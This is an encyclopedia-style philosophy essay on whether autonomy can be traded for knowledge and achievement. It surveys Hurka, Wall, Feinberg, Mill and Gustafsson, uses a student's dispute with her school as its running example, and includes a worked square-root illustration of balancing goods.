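# Trading autonomy against knowledge, achievement and other excellences

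## Perfectionist goods and the meanings of autonomy

In moral philosophy, perfectionism is the view that some things, called perfectionist goods, make a human life good or excellent whether or not the person living it desires or enjoys them. The usual examples are knowledge, friendship and achievement, where achievement means succeeding in a worthwhile or difficult aim through one's own competent effort. Thomas Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, finds the theory in Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas, Marx and Nietzsche, and adds moral virtue and aesthetic appreciation to the goods its defenders have historically named.

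Many perfectionists also count autonomy, or directing one's own life, as a good, but people often seem to gain the other goods at its expense. A father makes his daughter practise the violin, for example, or a novice puts herself under a teacher's orders for ten years. Each learner has less autonomy and, if all goes well, more of some other good. Whether such an exchange can be justified depends a good deal on whether autonomy is one excellence among several, to be weighed with the rest, or a master value. As a master value, it might outrank the others, be a condition of their worth, or limit how anyone may pursue them.

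Four philosophers have done much of the work on this problem. Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), derives the goods from human nature and weighs autonomy as one excellence among others. George Sher defends a state that promotes good lives, and he understands self-direction as acting on good reasons. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), places autonomy near the centre of a good life but holds that it has value only in the pursuit of worthwhile things. Steven Wall also gives autonomy a central place but disputes some of Raz's claims about the options it requires.

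### Goods that do not depend on wanting them

Two rivals to perfectionism tie a good life to the person's own attitudes and experiences. Hedonism holds that only pleasure is good in itself. Desire theories hold that things are good for a person because she wants them, or would want them under suitable conditions, such as full information. Take a sixteen-year-old with a rare gift for mathematics who wants to drop the subject. Suppose she would enjoy her life at least as much without it, and would still want to drop it if she knew everything about where it leads. Hedonists and desire theorists then have no grounds for saying that she loses anything by stopping. Perfectionists do, because they think that understanding mathematics and doing it well are good for reasons that do not depend on her attitude.

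According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists hold that the goodness of an object, activity or relationship does not depend on anyone's desiring it, and that a good need not be a pleasant state of mind or cause one. Perfectionists may still count some pleasures as goods, but they reject the claim that pleasures are the only goods.

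Perfectionists disagree about why the goods are good. Human nature perfectionism, the older version, holds that certain capacities (reason is the standard example) are fundamental to human beings, and that each good develops one of them to a high degree. Objective goods perfectionism drops the appeal to human nature and just lists the goods. A human nature perfectionist needs an account of human nature that yields believable goods and also explains why they are good, and the philosopher Dale Dorsey has given reasons to doubt that anyone can supply one. A perfectionist with a list avoids that problem, but she should have some explanation of why knowledge belongs on it and a complete set of bus tickets does not.

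The choice between versions of perfectionism matters in practice for someone with a rare gift. On Hurka's (1993) view, the goal is the fullest development of human nature, so a person of extraordinary potential who settles for a modest level has fallen short, however contented she is. If the goal is instead a successful life that realizes some objective goods, reaching a threshold may be enough. The student could reach it through history or music. Her gift for mathematics would give her a good opportunity, but letting it go would not be a failing.

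Neither version implies that one way of life is best for everyone. Talents differ, so different pursuits may best develop human nature in different people. Goods may also be incommensurable, meaning that they have no correct ranking or fixed rate of exchange; friendship and understanding are a plausible pair. This complicates talk of trading one good for another. If a year of self-direction and a year of calculus have no rate of exchange, a school can truthfully tell a student that she would gain the calculus, but it cannot show that she would be better off overall.

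The phrase "a good life" is also ambiguous. It can mean a life that goes well for the person who leads it, which philosophers call well-being, or it can mean an excellent life. These can differ, because excellence sometimes requires a person to sacrifice her own well-being for other people or for a cause. Autonomy could belong to either. Stanley Benn, an earlier writer on freedom, called it an excellence that people approach in varying degrees and rarely perfect. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, treats it as one component of well-being among several, because self-direction makes a person's life go better for her in one respect, whatever she thinks of it. The value of knowledge is ambiguous in the same way. A school that has shown only that mathematics would make a student's life more excellent has not shown that it would be better for her.

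Wall adds that the value of autonomy is adverbial. Hardly anyone sets out to be autonomous. People pursue a trade, a marriage or a cure for a disease, and any autonomy they realize lies in how they pursue it. So autonomy does not take time away from mathematics the way music does. The student can have both at once if she is in the classroom on her own terms, and the conflict arises when she would not be.

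### The student and her school

The student's school thinks she is about to make a mistake, and it has three options. It can forbid her to drop mathematics. It can leave the decision to her but steer it, with a prize for pupils who continue and a form that presents dropping mathematics as the exception. Or it can wait until she asks a mentor to decide for her, and then accept the mentor's decision.

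Suppose that she ends up continuing in all three cases. If she asked the mentor, she made an own trade: she gave up some of her self-direction to gain another good. If the school forbade or steered her, it made an imposed trade, in which someone else reduces a person's self-direction to gain another good for her. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg regarded own trades as ordinary. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) argued that freedom of action is one good among many, that people have got along with very little of it, and that rational people often exchange large amounts of it for other things, including simple contentment. He also noted that stopping an adult from making such an exchange is itself an imposition. A school that refused to let a grown student hand a decision to her mentor, because it thought she should decide for herself, would be overruling her for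 the sake of her freedom.

Imposed trades are usually cases of paternalism. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, defines this as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because of a belief that this will improve her welfare or in some way promote her interests, values or good. One of his examples is a philosophy department that requires a student to take logic. A ban on dropping mathematics is also paternalistic if the school imposes it for the student's sake. If the school mainly wants to protect its examination results, the ban may be objectionable, but it is not paternalism.

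Steering is harder to classify, because the student can still tick the other box. Dworkin discusses the "nudge", a term popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein for any arrangement of choices that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding an option or significantly altering economic incentives. The school's form may qualify, as automatic enrolment in a pension plan does, but a large cash prize does not. More importantly, Thaler and Sunstein propose to nudge people towards goals they already hold, whereas the school is steering the student towards a good that she has weighed and does not want. Dworkin reserves the term "strong paternalism" for interference with a person's ends, as opposed to her choice of means, and the school's form looks like a mild instance of it. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a definition of paternalism broad enough to cover the form. It includes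 interference with a person's decision-making as well as with her liberty, and interference that is merely indifferent to her values.

When the student asks the mentor to decide, her consent means the decision is not paternalistic. Dworkin thinks any sensible view must distinguish good done to people at their request from good imposed on them against their will.

Her age complicates this. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of individual freedom, limits its principle to persons "of full age". According to Dworkin, Mill puts the burden of proof on those who resist paternalism when the person is a child, and on the paternalist when the person is an adult of sound mind. Feinberg holds that parents have a duty to keep as many as possible of a child's central options open until she can decide for herself how to use them. A school could keep the student in mathematics on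 that ground alone, without believing that mathematics is good in itself. But this argument trades autonomy now for autonomy later, so it no longer applies once she is an adult. The perfectionist argument has no such limit. If knowledge is an excellence worth an imposed loss of self-direction at sixteen, we need an explanation of why it is not worth the same loss at thirty. Feinberg's list of the critical decisions that belong to the adult alone begins with what courses of study to take.

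An older doubt is also whether restricting a person's autonomy can give her the excellence it is meant to secure. Kant held that we cannot have a duty to promote the perfection of others, and the usual explanation is that many perfectionist goods require the person's own self-direction. A school can make a student attend class, but she may still understand nothing. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry on perfectionism accepts the point but warns against overstating it, since others can often create the conditions in which a person develops herself, even when they cannot do it for her.

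### Four senses of autonomy

How much autonomy each course costs the student depends on what the word means. Feinberg found four meanings in use: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of governing oneself, an ideal of character built on that condition, and the authority to govern oneself, on the analogy of a sovereign state. For the purpose of weighing autonomy against other goods it helps to split the actual condition in two, because a person can govern a particular choice without governing her life. The ideal can then stand for the full development of the capacity and the life that expresses it. That leaves these four senses:

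- Autonomy as a capacity is the ability to deliberate, to judge and to act on one's judgment. A person has it while asleep, and a newborn child does not have it yet.
- Autonomy in choices is the exercise of that ability on a particular occasion, free of manipulation and with something real to choose between.
- Autonomy as a way of living is the continuing practice of making one's own decisions over a whole life, or a long stretch of one.
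- Autonomy as a claim is a person's right to be the one who decides, within the part of life that is hers, whether or not she decides well.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* suggests treating the capacity for autonomy as the basis of the other notions. Someone who exercises it effectively is in the condition of autonomy, and the ideal consists of the traits that go with its complete development. Philosophers dispute what the capacity involves. Accounts surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) generally require both competence, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity, which means that the desires a person acts on must in some sense be her own. Harry Frankfurt's influential proposal is that a desire is her own when she has a second-order desire to be moved by it. Critics have replied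 that manipulation can affect second-order desires as easily as others, so each level of endorsement would need another above it to support it. Some philosophers have answered by adding a historical condition that the way a person came to have her desires must be free of distortion.

The autonomy of a choice and the autonomy of a life need separate treatment because either can exist without the other. An addicted smoker may direct her life admirably but have no control over her smoking. Someone else may make a single wholehearted decision that leaves her nothing further to decide.

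Capacity, choice and way of living all come in degrees, so we can ask how much of them a person would lose in an exchange and what she would get for it. Feinberg, by contrast, models the right to autonomy on national sovereignty, which a single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes as truly as a squadron of jets over its capital, though less seriously. On that model, no amount of calculus that a competent adult might learn would give others the right to overrule her. Talk of trades fits the other three senses better, and many disputes about whether autonomy "outweighs" knowledge confuse a good that can be weighed with a right that is supposed to settle who does the weighing.

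### Mill's women who choose to give up choosing

An example from Mill shows how much the senses of autonomy can differ. In *On Liberty* he discusses Mormon polygamy, which he disliked intensely and called "a riveting of the chains of one half of the community". He nonetheless insisted that the women entered it as freely as women entered any other form of marriage. That claim is open to challenge, and Richard Arneson, a philosopher who has written on Mill's anti-paternalism, suspects that Mill doubted it himself, given that society tolerated only one form of marriage or spinsterhood. Wall sets the history aside and stipulates that the women choose autonomously, to see what follows.

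On that stipulation, each woman has the capacity for self-government when she marries, and marrying does not remove it. Her decision to marry is autonomous, and by making it she exercises her claim to decide. Anyone who stopped the wedding for her own good would infringe that claim. Yet her husband makes the decisions in the life that follows, so as a way of living it has very little autonomy.

Arneson had written that such a wife does "live autonomously", because she is living out a fate that she chose for herself without coercion. Feinberg agreed with most of his analysis but objected to that phrase. A person can autonomously choose a life in which she forfeits all later self-government, and Feinberg thought it would be misleading to say that she then lives autonomously, although her life remains autonomously chosen. He thought that the autonomous choice was enough to make interference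 wrong. The distinction became a standard one after Feinberg repeated it in *Harm to Self* (1986). Wall uses it for a different purpose, arguing that living autonomously, rather than having autonomously chosen one's life, contributes to a person's well-being. The women lose a great deal of future autonomy through their choice, and an account on which a free choice at the start makes the whole life autonomous cannot recognize that loss.

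Wall's reading of autonomy faces an objection. If a woman who chose freely and rationally does not count as autonomous because her chosen life places her under another's authority, then "autonomous" starts to mean living in a way that liberals approve of. Theorists who want a neutral concept that people with very different ideals could share have good reason to resist this. The objection is less of a problem for perfectionists, who already believe that some lives contain more good than others. They can say that the woman has lost one good without saying that she chose badly, since she may have gained others, such as devotion or community, that matter more to her.

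Wall also does not count every commitment as a loss. Marriages between equals close off options too, and binding oneself is one of the main ways people lead their lives on their own terms. An equal marriage differs from the kind that troubled Mill because its partners still have enough left to decide. The extent of the commitment matters in the same way for the student and her mentor. If she asks him to settle one question about one subject, she gives up a little autonomy in choices and almost none as a way of living. If she asked him to run her education, friendships and career until she is thirty, she would be much closer to the position of the wives Mill described, however freely she made the request.

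### Four ways to lose self-direction

The school's three courses and Mill's example involve different kinds of loss. A person may have fewer options, be steered by someone else, hand over her decisions, or lose the capacity to decide.

A ban leaves the student with fewer options. To show that options matter in their own right, Wall borrows Raz's case of a man who has fallen by accident into a pit with enough food and water to keep him alive. His mind is sound and nobody is giving him commands, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms because the pit offers him no meaningful choices. Having too few options therefore damages autonomy in choices and, when it lasts, autonomy as a way of living, though the capacity for autonomy can remain intact. Whether it damages autonomy as a claim depends on who closed the options. A ban imposed on a competent adult may well violate that person's rights,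 while an accidental fall does not. Wall thinks people exaggerate this difference when the only question is how good someone's range of options is, since a pandemic can cancel the same journey that a government can.

Even an option that the student would have turned down can matter. Wall imagines someone who deliberates among several possibilities, picks the one that seems best and then finds out that it was the only one he had. He would have made the same choice if the others had been available, but he still judges that his choice lacked something. The student would have the same complaint if she decided to go on with mathematics and learned a year later that the school would never have let her stop.

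More options are not always better. Some options entice people away from plans they care about. Wall's extreme example is the song of the Sirens, and a milder one is video games for a student with a weakness for them. Other options are vital, in Wall's term, because a person has already built her life around them, as a farmer may have built his around a family farm. So how much a student loses under the ban depends on what she would have done with the time. If she has been composing music since she was nine and needs those hours to continue, she loses far more by being kept in mathematics than a classmate who planned to spend them sleeping.

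Steering leaves a person's options in place but influences how they choose among them. Wall imagines a man with exemplary powers of reflection, where a manipulator controls his surroundings and so decides where those powers lead him. The man's capacity is intact, but his life is subject to another person's will. Such steering first damages autonomy in choices and, if it goes on for years, autonomy as a way of living. If it is done without consent and in order to close a person's options, it also violates that person's claim. Feinberg thought this the most obviously impermissible form of what he called behaviour control.

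Plenty of influence does no such damage. Sunstein's list of nudges includes reminders, warnings and the disclosure of a bank card's interest rate, all of which give people information they can use in deciding. Painting the lines on a road closer together before a bend works differently, by giving drivers the illusion that they are going too fast. A teacher who shows a student a beautiful proof and a school that designs its form so that she will not notice the choice are both trying to change the outcome, but only the school is trying to bypass her judgment. The exact boundary is much harder to draw, and Sher's view, which ties self-direction to reasons, is one attempt.

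A person can hand over her decisions without anyone closing an option or manipulating her, as Mill's wives do on their wedding day and the student does when she goes to her mentor. Handing them over is itself an autonomous choice and an exercise of her claim to decide, so what she loses is autonomy as a way of living, in proportion to how much she gives away and for how long. It also matters a great deal whether she can take the decisions back. Feinberg considers people who bind their later selves, such as Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he ordered while the Sirens sang. Feinberg thinks the sailors were right to refuse him because the later order was hardly voluntary. That reason doesn't apply if the student asks her mentor to hold her to mathematics and comes back in March, calm and with reasons, to say that she has changed her mind. Feinberg admits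 that the hardest case is the one in which both decisions are equally voluntary, and his theory inclines him to side with the earlier one if the person expressly gave up her right to revoke it. Whatever she hands over, she remains responsible for what she does, just as a voluntary slave who kills on his master's orders is still a murderer.

Loss of the capacity is the most serious of the four, since the other senses depend on it. Drugs or injury can cause it quickly, and Mill thought neglect could do something similar slowly. In what Feinberg calls Mill's "moral muscles" argument, the faculties of perception, judgment and moral preference improve only with use, as muscles do. Using them requires constant choosing, which in turn requires the freedom to make even foolish choices. If Mill is right, a habit of handing decisions over can gradually weaken the ability to take them back, even if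 no single instance does harm. Mill argued for this without measuring it, and evidence is needed to show how fast such powers decline and whether decline in one area spreads to others.

Damage to a person's capacity for autonomy also weakens her claim to decide for herself. Feinberg gives a person authority over her own affairs so long as she is capable of deciding, and the Stanford encyclopedia's entry on autonomy describes the lack of autonomy, as in young children, as a condition that allows or invites paternalism. So if a person loses enough of her judgment through a trade she chose, she can be left exposed to trades imposed by others that she would once have had the right to refuse.

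## Autonomy weighed as one excellence among several

Hurka gives autonomy no special rank among the excellences, so a large enough gain in knowledge or achievement can make up for losing some of it. His theory needs an argument that autonomy is an excellence and an account of how excellences combine. He published the argument in 1987 as "Why Value Autonomy?" and used it again in *Perfectionism*.

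### Why refused options might matter

Suppose two students study mathematics, learn the same theorems and enjoy them equally. One could have taken any of ten subjects, while the other's school teaches only mathematics. If autonomy is good in itself, the first student's life is better in one respect. A perfectionist has to explain what that respect is, because options a person never takes seem to add nothing to her life.

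Hurka's explanation appeals to agency, which he understands as making a causal impact on the world and determining facts about it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets out the argument in order to attack it, in Gustafsson (2020), *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agency is an ideal worth realizing for its own sake.
2. A person realizes it to a greater extent when she determines more facts.
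3. Someone who chooses from several options determines that she takes one of them and also that she does not take the others. Someone with a single option does not determine these further facts.
4. So a person who chooses from several options realizes agency more fully, and her life is better in that respect, even if she would have done the same thing without a choice.

In Hurka's illustration, a person with ten options can "say no nine times", and she is responsible for those refusals. A person whose only option is the best of the ten can still take it, but she refuses nothing.

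The argument concerns autonomy in choices, and it explains what was missing in Wall's case of the man who deliberates among several options and then learns that only one was ever open to him. He rejected the others, but his refusals determined nothing. The value also comes in degrees, so it can be weighed against knowledge. The argument gives other people a reason to want the student to have options, just as they have a reason to want her to understand calculus, but it does not establish a right to choose.

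Perfectionists who already value achievement have some reason to accept the first premise, since achievement is also a matter of making a difference through one's own effort. The second premise is more doubtful. On Hurka's view, the value of autonomy grows with the number of options, even when the extra options are clearly worse than those a person already has. Gustafsson asks us to imagine an employer who lets an employee lower her salary to any smaller amount, without pressuring her to do so. She ignores the offer. She now has many more options to refuse, but it is hard to believe that her life is better as a result. Hurka had considered the objection that trivial options, which have no bearing on goals that structure days or years of a life, do not seem to add anything valuable. Gustafsson points out that a large pay cut is not trivial in that sense.

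Counting only refusals that give something up would be a natural repair, but it leads to a paradox. On this view, the student who turns down music loses something that mathematics cannot supply, while the employee who turns down a pay cut loses nothing. Gustafsson considers three ways of dealing with insurance: buying it, going without it, and getting it free. A reasonable person could prefer buying to going without, or the reverse, so a choice between those two should offer more valuable freedom than being made to buy. Adding the free policy cannot make that freedom worse. But every rational person would take the free policy, so on the repaired view the other two options add nothing, and having all three offers no more valuable freedom than being given the free policy. It follows that being given a free policy offers more valuable freedom than being made to buy one, even though neither person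 has any choice.

Gustafsson avoids the paradox by denying that freedom of choice has any value in itself, although he agrees that it often helps people get better outcomes. On Hurka's view, a person with all three options has more valuable freedom than a person who simply receives the free policy, because she can refuse the other two. Hurka can therefore block the paradox, but he must then count the refused pay cuts as well.

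Gustafsson also argues directly that such refusals are worthless. If someone can choose among three free insurance policies that differ in no way worth caring about, she gains nothing over having just one of them. Replacing two of the three with worse options, buying a policy and going without, can hardly make her freedom more valuable. So the choice among buying insurance, going without and getting it free should be worth no more than the free policy alone.

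The dispute affects how autonomy is traded against other excellences. If Gustafsson is right, a ban on dropping mathematics is bad for the student only because she loses what she would have gained from the alternatives and because of any harm to her motivation and judgment. On Hurka's view, the loss of choice also counts in itself, and the rest of his theory determines how its weight combines with others.

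### Three ways to compare goods

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism, Hurka's theory requires us to pursue the greatest development of all human beings at all times, and to weigh other people's perfection equally with our own. This makes it a form of maximizing consequentialism, in which acts are judged only by how much good they produce. Consent has no independent weight. If a trade someone chooses and a trade imposed on them lead to the same amounts of autonomy, knowledge and everything else, the two rank equally. One person's achievement could also offset another person's loss of autonomy.

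To maximize, we need some way of comparing one good with another. The strongest comparison is lexical, like the order of words in a dictionary, where the first letter decides and later letters only break ties. If autonomy were a master value, lexically prior to knowledge and the other goods, the smallest loss of autonomy would outweigh any gain in them. The student could not rightly let her mentor pick a single textbook for her, even if his choice would teach her more than she could learn alone in a lifetime.

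Hurka's *Value Theory*, a survey of theories of the good, calls lexical claims "in general dubious". His example is the old idea that virtue is infinitely better than pleasure. If it were, a virtuous person's life of unremitting agony would be overwhelmingly good, and it would be worse if it contained slightly less virtue and a great deal of ecstasy. More generally, he argues, whatever makes something good to some degree also seems to make it good enough to outweigh other goods at least sometimes. The same reasoning applies to a lexical priority for knowledge, which would justify taking away all of a person's freedom in order to teach her one more fact.

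A constant comparison gives two goods a fixed rate of exchange. One unit of autonomy might be worth one unit of knowledge, or three, but the rate stays the same however much of each a person has. Economists draw such comparisons with indifference curves, which connect combinations of equal value, and a constant rate produces straight lines. The problem is that if it is worth giving up an hour of self-direction for an hour of instruction, it is worth giving up the next hour on the same terms, and so on until the person decides nothing for herself.

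Hurka prefers a third kind of comparison, which he calls balancing. The relative value of a little more of each good depends on how much of each a person already has. The indifference curves bend, so someone with a lot of knowledge and very little autonomy needs a large gain in knowledge to make up for losing any more autonomy. In a discussion of whether knowledge can make up for a lack of pleasure, Hurka (2019) still thought a pluralist theory might do better with this structure.

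Balancing makes a well-rounded life an ideal, but Hurka argues in *The Well-Rounded Life*, an article that also became a chapter of *Perfectionism*, that most people's best lives involve moderate specialization in one or a few goods. He reaches this conclusion by combining the ideal with the practical benefits and drawbacks of trying to balance one's pursuits. For example, a mathematician who divides her week equally among mathematics, sculpture and politics will probably do none of them well. This is his answer to the objection that balancing favours the dabbler who is fairly good at everything.

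This defence of specialization does not apply well to autonomy. The mathematician specializes because her time is limited, but autonomy does not take time away from mathematics. A student who gives up autonomy to learn more needs another justification, such as her mentor's better judgment about which problems to attempt next.

### A trade with numbers

The following figures are only an illustration, and they are not Hurka's own. Suppose that we could measure autonomy and knowledge in units, and that

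value = √autonomy + √knowledge

Because the formula takes square roots, going from 1 unit of autonomy to 4 adds as much value as going from 49 to 64. Each unit therefore adds more when a person has few of them, as Hurka wants.

Suppose two people can each give up 15 units of autonomy to gain 28 units of knowledge, and we measure how well each life goes by adding the square roots of the two amounts. The first is a university student who makes nearly all her own decisions. She has 64 units of autonomy and 36 of knowledge, for a total of 8 + 6 = 14. After the trade she has 49 and 64, for a total of 7 + 8 = 15, so she is better off. The second has spent years under a strict master and has learned a great deal. He has 16 units of autonomy and 64 of knowledge, for a total of 4 + 8 = 12. After the trade he has 1 and 92, for a total of about 10.6, so he is worse off.

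| Way of comparing | Student (64 autonomy, 36 knowledge) | Novice (16 autonomy, 64 knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy lexically first | Worse | Worse |
| Constant rate of one for one | Better: 100 to 113 | Better: 80 to 93 |
| Balancing, with square roots | Better: 14 to 15 | Worse: 12 to about 10.6 |

The student needs 13 more units of knowledge to make up for losing 15 units of autonomy, while the novice needs 57. Weighing can therefore protect a minimum of autonomy without ranking autonomy first.

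The square-root formula protects autonomy only up to a point, since 80 more units of knowledge would still make up for the novice's losing all the autonomy he has. We could prevent this by multiplying the two goods instead of adding their square roots. A life with no autonomy would then have no value, however much knowledge it contained. Both formulas are forms of balancing, so someone who accepts balancing still has to decide whether other goods can ever make up for losing all autonomy.

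Balancing strongly protects the novice's autonomy, but it has the less comfortable implication that people with a lot of autonomy and little knowledge get very little protection. They can lose some autonomy and still have plenty. A man who has always done as he pleased and learned almost nothing might have 100 units of autonomy and 1 unit of knowledge. On the square-root formula, his gaining 8 units of knowledge would make up for losing 36 units of autonomy. If the weights were the whole of Hurka's theory, it would seem to recommend a good deal of compulsory education for adults.

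### The asymmetry argument

Hurka's second argument for liberty, which he calls the asymmetry argument, would apply even if autonomy had no value in itself. Although everyone should want the greatest perfection for everyone, each person can do far more to develop her own excellence than anyone else's. The main reason, which also underlies Kant's doubt about perfecting others, is that other people can help create the conditions for a person's excellence but cannot exercise it for her. If a state or school uses force, it can reliably change only what she outwardly does, and the threat of punishment may become her reason for doing it.

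The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on perfectionism concludes from the same limit that, in practice, each person may do best to concentrate on her own perfection, even if everyone's counts equally in principle.

Suppose, in the worked example, that the university student's school compels her to make the trade. She is certain to lose 15 units of autonomy, but she gains the 28 units of knowledge only if she engages with what she is made to study. If she does, her total rises from 14 to 15. If she does not, she has 49 units of autonomy and her original 36 of knowledge, and her total falls to 13. So the compulsion is worth it on average only if she is more likely than not to engage. She would probably be much more likely to engage if she had chosen the course herself. Consent has no weight of its own in the theory, but the theory can still favour chosen trades over imposed ones because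 people learn more when they are willing.

The argument is strongest where the good depends most on the learner's own interest and thought. It is much weaker for skills that people can acquire reluctantly, such as reading or multiplication, which they also need to develop other excellences later. A perfectionist can therefore defend compulsory schooling for children while opposing compulsory mathematics for adults. This partly explains why an imposed loss of autonomy might be justified at sixteen but not at thirty. An adult already has the basic skills, has commitments that compulsion would disrupt, and usually knows more than officials do about what she could do well. But these are differences of degree, so the argument gives no objection in principle to forcing a thirty-year-old to learn the skills if she lacked them and force would work.

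Hurka applies his account of liberty to laws that enforce sexual morality and to paternalistic laws. Supporters of a law against homosexual acts, for example, might argue that it makes citizens better. They would first have to show that the forbidden relationships contain less of some excellence. Hurka suggests that the value of a loving relationship may lie in deep enjoyment, thorough knowledge of another person, shared goals that develop over many years, and care for the other's happiness and character. None of these depends on the sex of the partners. Even if the supporters could show that one kind of relationship was better, the law could at most prevent the other kind. It could not produce a good marriage, which requires the couple's own affection and effort. The law would also take away a choice that shapes decades of a person's life, so on Hurka's account of agency it would greatly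 reduce autonomy.

Hurka's theory does not rule out paternalism in principle, because some gain could outweigh a loss of autonomy. A law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets might be justified on this basis. A helmet protects a rider whether or not he wants to wear it, so the asymmetry argument does not apply. He loses only the option of riding bareheaded, and the helmet protects the brain he needs for every other excellence. A law requiring him to attend evening classes in philosophy would restrict him more, and its benefit would depend on an interest that the law cannot give him. Hurka's premises therefore allow some paternalism that prevents serious and lasting damage, but give much less support to paternalism that tries to cultivate people.

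People who, like Feinberg, treat autonomy as a right will still think this misses the main objection to the helmet law, which is that the decision belongs to the rider. On Hurka's view, showing that the law does more good than harm answers the rider's complaint.

Hurka opposes coercion but argues, against the philosopher Will Kymlicka, that the state need not be neutral about good lives. A government could leave every option open and still pay for orchestras, universities and national parks. On Hurka's account, a subsidy would not obviously reduce autonomy, since a student offered a prize for studying mathematics can still decline.

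Hurka's account of agency has a gap. A school that steers a student with a misleading form leaves her with as many options as before, and she still picks one and passes over the others. If agency depended only on how many facts she determined, the steering would not reduce her agency. Hurka could reply that she must be responsible for refusing the other options, and that she is not fully responsible if she did not notice an option or refused it because someone deceived her. The reply is plausible, but it requires an account of which influences weaken responsibility, and counting options does not provide one.

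### Where the exchange rate comes from

Hurka bases his comparisons on judgments about cases. Suikkanen (2013) explains in *Review of Thomas Hurka's Drawing Morals* that Hurka follows a group of British philosophers working between about 1870 and the 1950s, including Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore. They held that ethical truths cannot be derived from truths about anything else, and many of them looked for a few general principles that would fit our considered judgments about particular cases. On this method, we ask whether the novice would be better off with more freedom or more learning, then draw a curve that agrees with our answer.

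In a review of *Drawing Morals*, a collection of Hurka's essays, Bradford (2011) says that graphs of this kind illustrate a view and help people notice new aspects of it, but are not meant to make or block objections. She thinks Hurka shows how much philosophers can learn from describing the structure of a view without giving it a foundation, but does not show that foundations are unnecessary. She also thinks it reasonable to be somewhat sceptical of a theory when we look for an explanation of it and cannot find one.

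The curves are therefore of little help to two people who disagree about the novice. If one thinks mastery is worth ten years of obedience and the other thinks it isn't, each can draw a balancing curve that fits her view. The method does impose some consistency. Someone who adopts the square-root formula and says the student breaks even with 13 units of knowledge has to say the novice needs 57. If that seems wrong to her, she must change the formula or reconsider her judgment about the student.

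Comparisons between autonomy and other goods also depend on the choice of units. If one unit of autonomy is worth two units of knowledge, autonomy seems to be the greater good. But if the unit of autonomy were a quarter of the size, it would be worth half a unit of knowledge, and knowledge would seem greater. In *Value Theory*, Hurka concludes that, strictly speaking, we cannot say that one good is finitely greater than another. The equal weights in the square-root formula have the same problem, since they mean nothing until someone specifies how much self-direction makes up a unit.

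Counting refusals doesn't give us a natural unit, because the count depends on how we divide up the options. A school-leaver who could attend any of forty universities can be described as having forty options, or just one, going to university. Similarly, Gustafsson's employee can refuse as many lower salaries as we list.

Hurka offers a looser way to say that one good is greater than another. For practical purposes, it is greater if most people should spend most of their time on it, or should usually prefer it when the two conflict. Comparing time spent works reasonably well for knowledge and friendship, but it is little help with autonomy, because people do not set aside time for it. That leaves the question of which good people should prefer when autonomy and knowledge conflict, which we had hoped to settle with the exchange rate.

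In *Perfectionism*, Hurka ranks physical perfection below the development of theoretical reason, which knowledge realizes, and of practical reason, which achievement realizes. He treats the last two as roughly equal. Autonomy is not one of the three, although his argument from agency suggests that it belongs with practical reason. If it does, the rough equality might be a starting point for weighing practical reason as a whole against knowledge. But we would still not know how much of the value of practical reason comes from having chosen among options and how much from succeeding in what one chose. Without knowing that, we could not work out whether a student who is made to study mathematics gains overall, since she may lose some autonomy and gain both knowledge and achievement.

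We also need to decide over what period to balance autonomy and knowledge. Suppose one woman spends the first half of her working life under a master and the second half working independently. In the first half she has 4 units of autonomy and gains 100 units of knowledge, and in the second half the figures are reversed. Another woman has 52 units of each in both halves. Over their whole lives, both have 104 units of autonomy and 104 of knowledge, so a rule that balances lifetime totals ranks them equally. If we instead apply the square-root formula to each half and add the results, the first woman's total is 24 and the second's is about 28.8. Apprenticeships therefore look much better on the first rule than on the second. Wall supports the longer view in *Autonomy and Options*, where he argues that autonomy at one stage of life should matter for what it contributes to the autonomy of the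 whole. However, he compares autonomy only with autonomy and does not say how knowledge should be counted.

Hurka's later work changes parts of this picture but doesn't supply the missing rate. *Value Theory* is less committed to balance than *Perfectionism* was. In it, Hurka calls two opposing views initially plausible: that a person should be well-rounded, and that a person should pick one good and achieve as much of it as possible. On the second view, once the novice has far more knowledge than autonomy, the best thing he can do is add to his knowledge, which would weaken the case for protecting his remaining autonomy.

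According to reviews by Suikkanen and in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hurka's popular book *The Best Things in Life* (2010) is about pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and love, a list that does not include autonomy as a separate good. The omission is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, since he reprinted "Why Value Autonomy?" in *Drawing Morals* a year later. He may think of autonomy as he sometimes thinks of love, which he says may combine other goods to a very high degree rather than being a separate good. If autonomy's value is part of the value of achievement, then a person who gives up choices in order to achieve more is trading one form of a good for another, which weakens the case for protecting a separate minimum of autonomy.

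Hurka's later work also makes imposed trades harder to justify in one way. He now takes seriously theories that count pleasure and the avoidance of pain as goods alongside the perfectionist ones. On these theories, a student's misery in a class she hates would count against keeping her there. He also describes a stronger view, found in Mill, on which an activity such as reading poetry has little value unless the person enjoys it for its own sake. On that view, most of the 28 units of knowledge would be worth very little to a student who never came to care about them.

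## Whether knowledge and achievement require self-direction

The worked example treated autonomy and knowledge as separate goods, so a student could lose 15 units of autonomy and still gain all 28 units of knowledge. But if knowledge or achievement is good partly because the person directed it herself, taking away her self-direction also reduces the value she gains in return.

### Mill's automatons and Kant's argument

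In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines "automatons in human form" that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try legal cases, and even put up churches and say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the people of his own day for these machines, though he regarded them as starved specimens of what people could become. Since the houses and the corn would be the same, the loss must lie in the people who no longer do the work.

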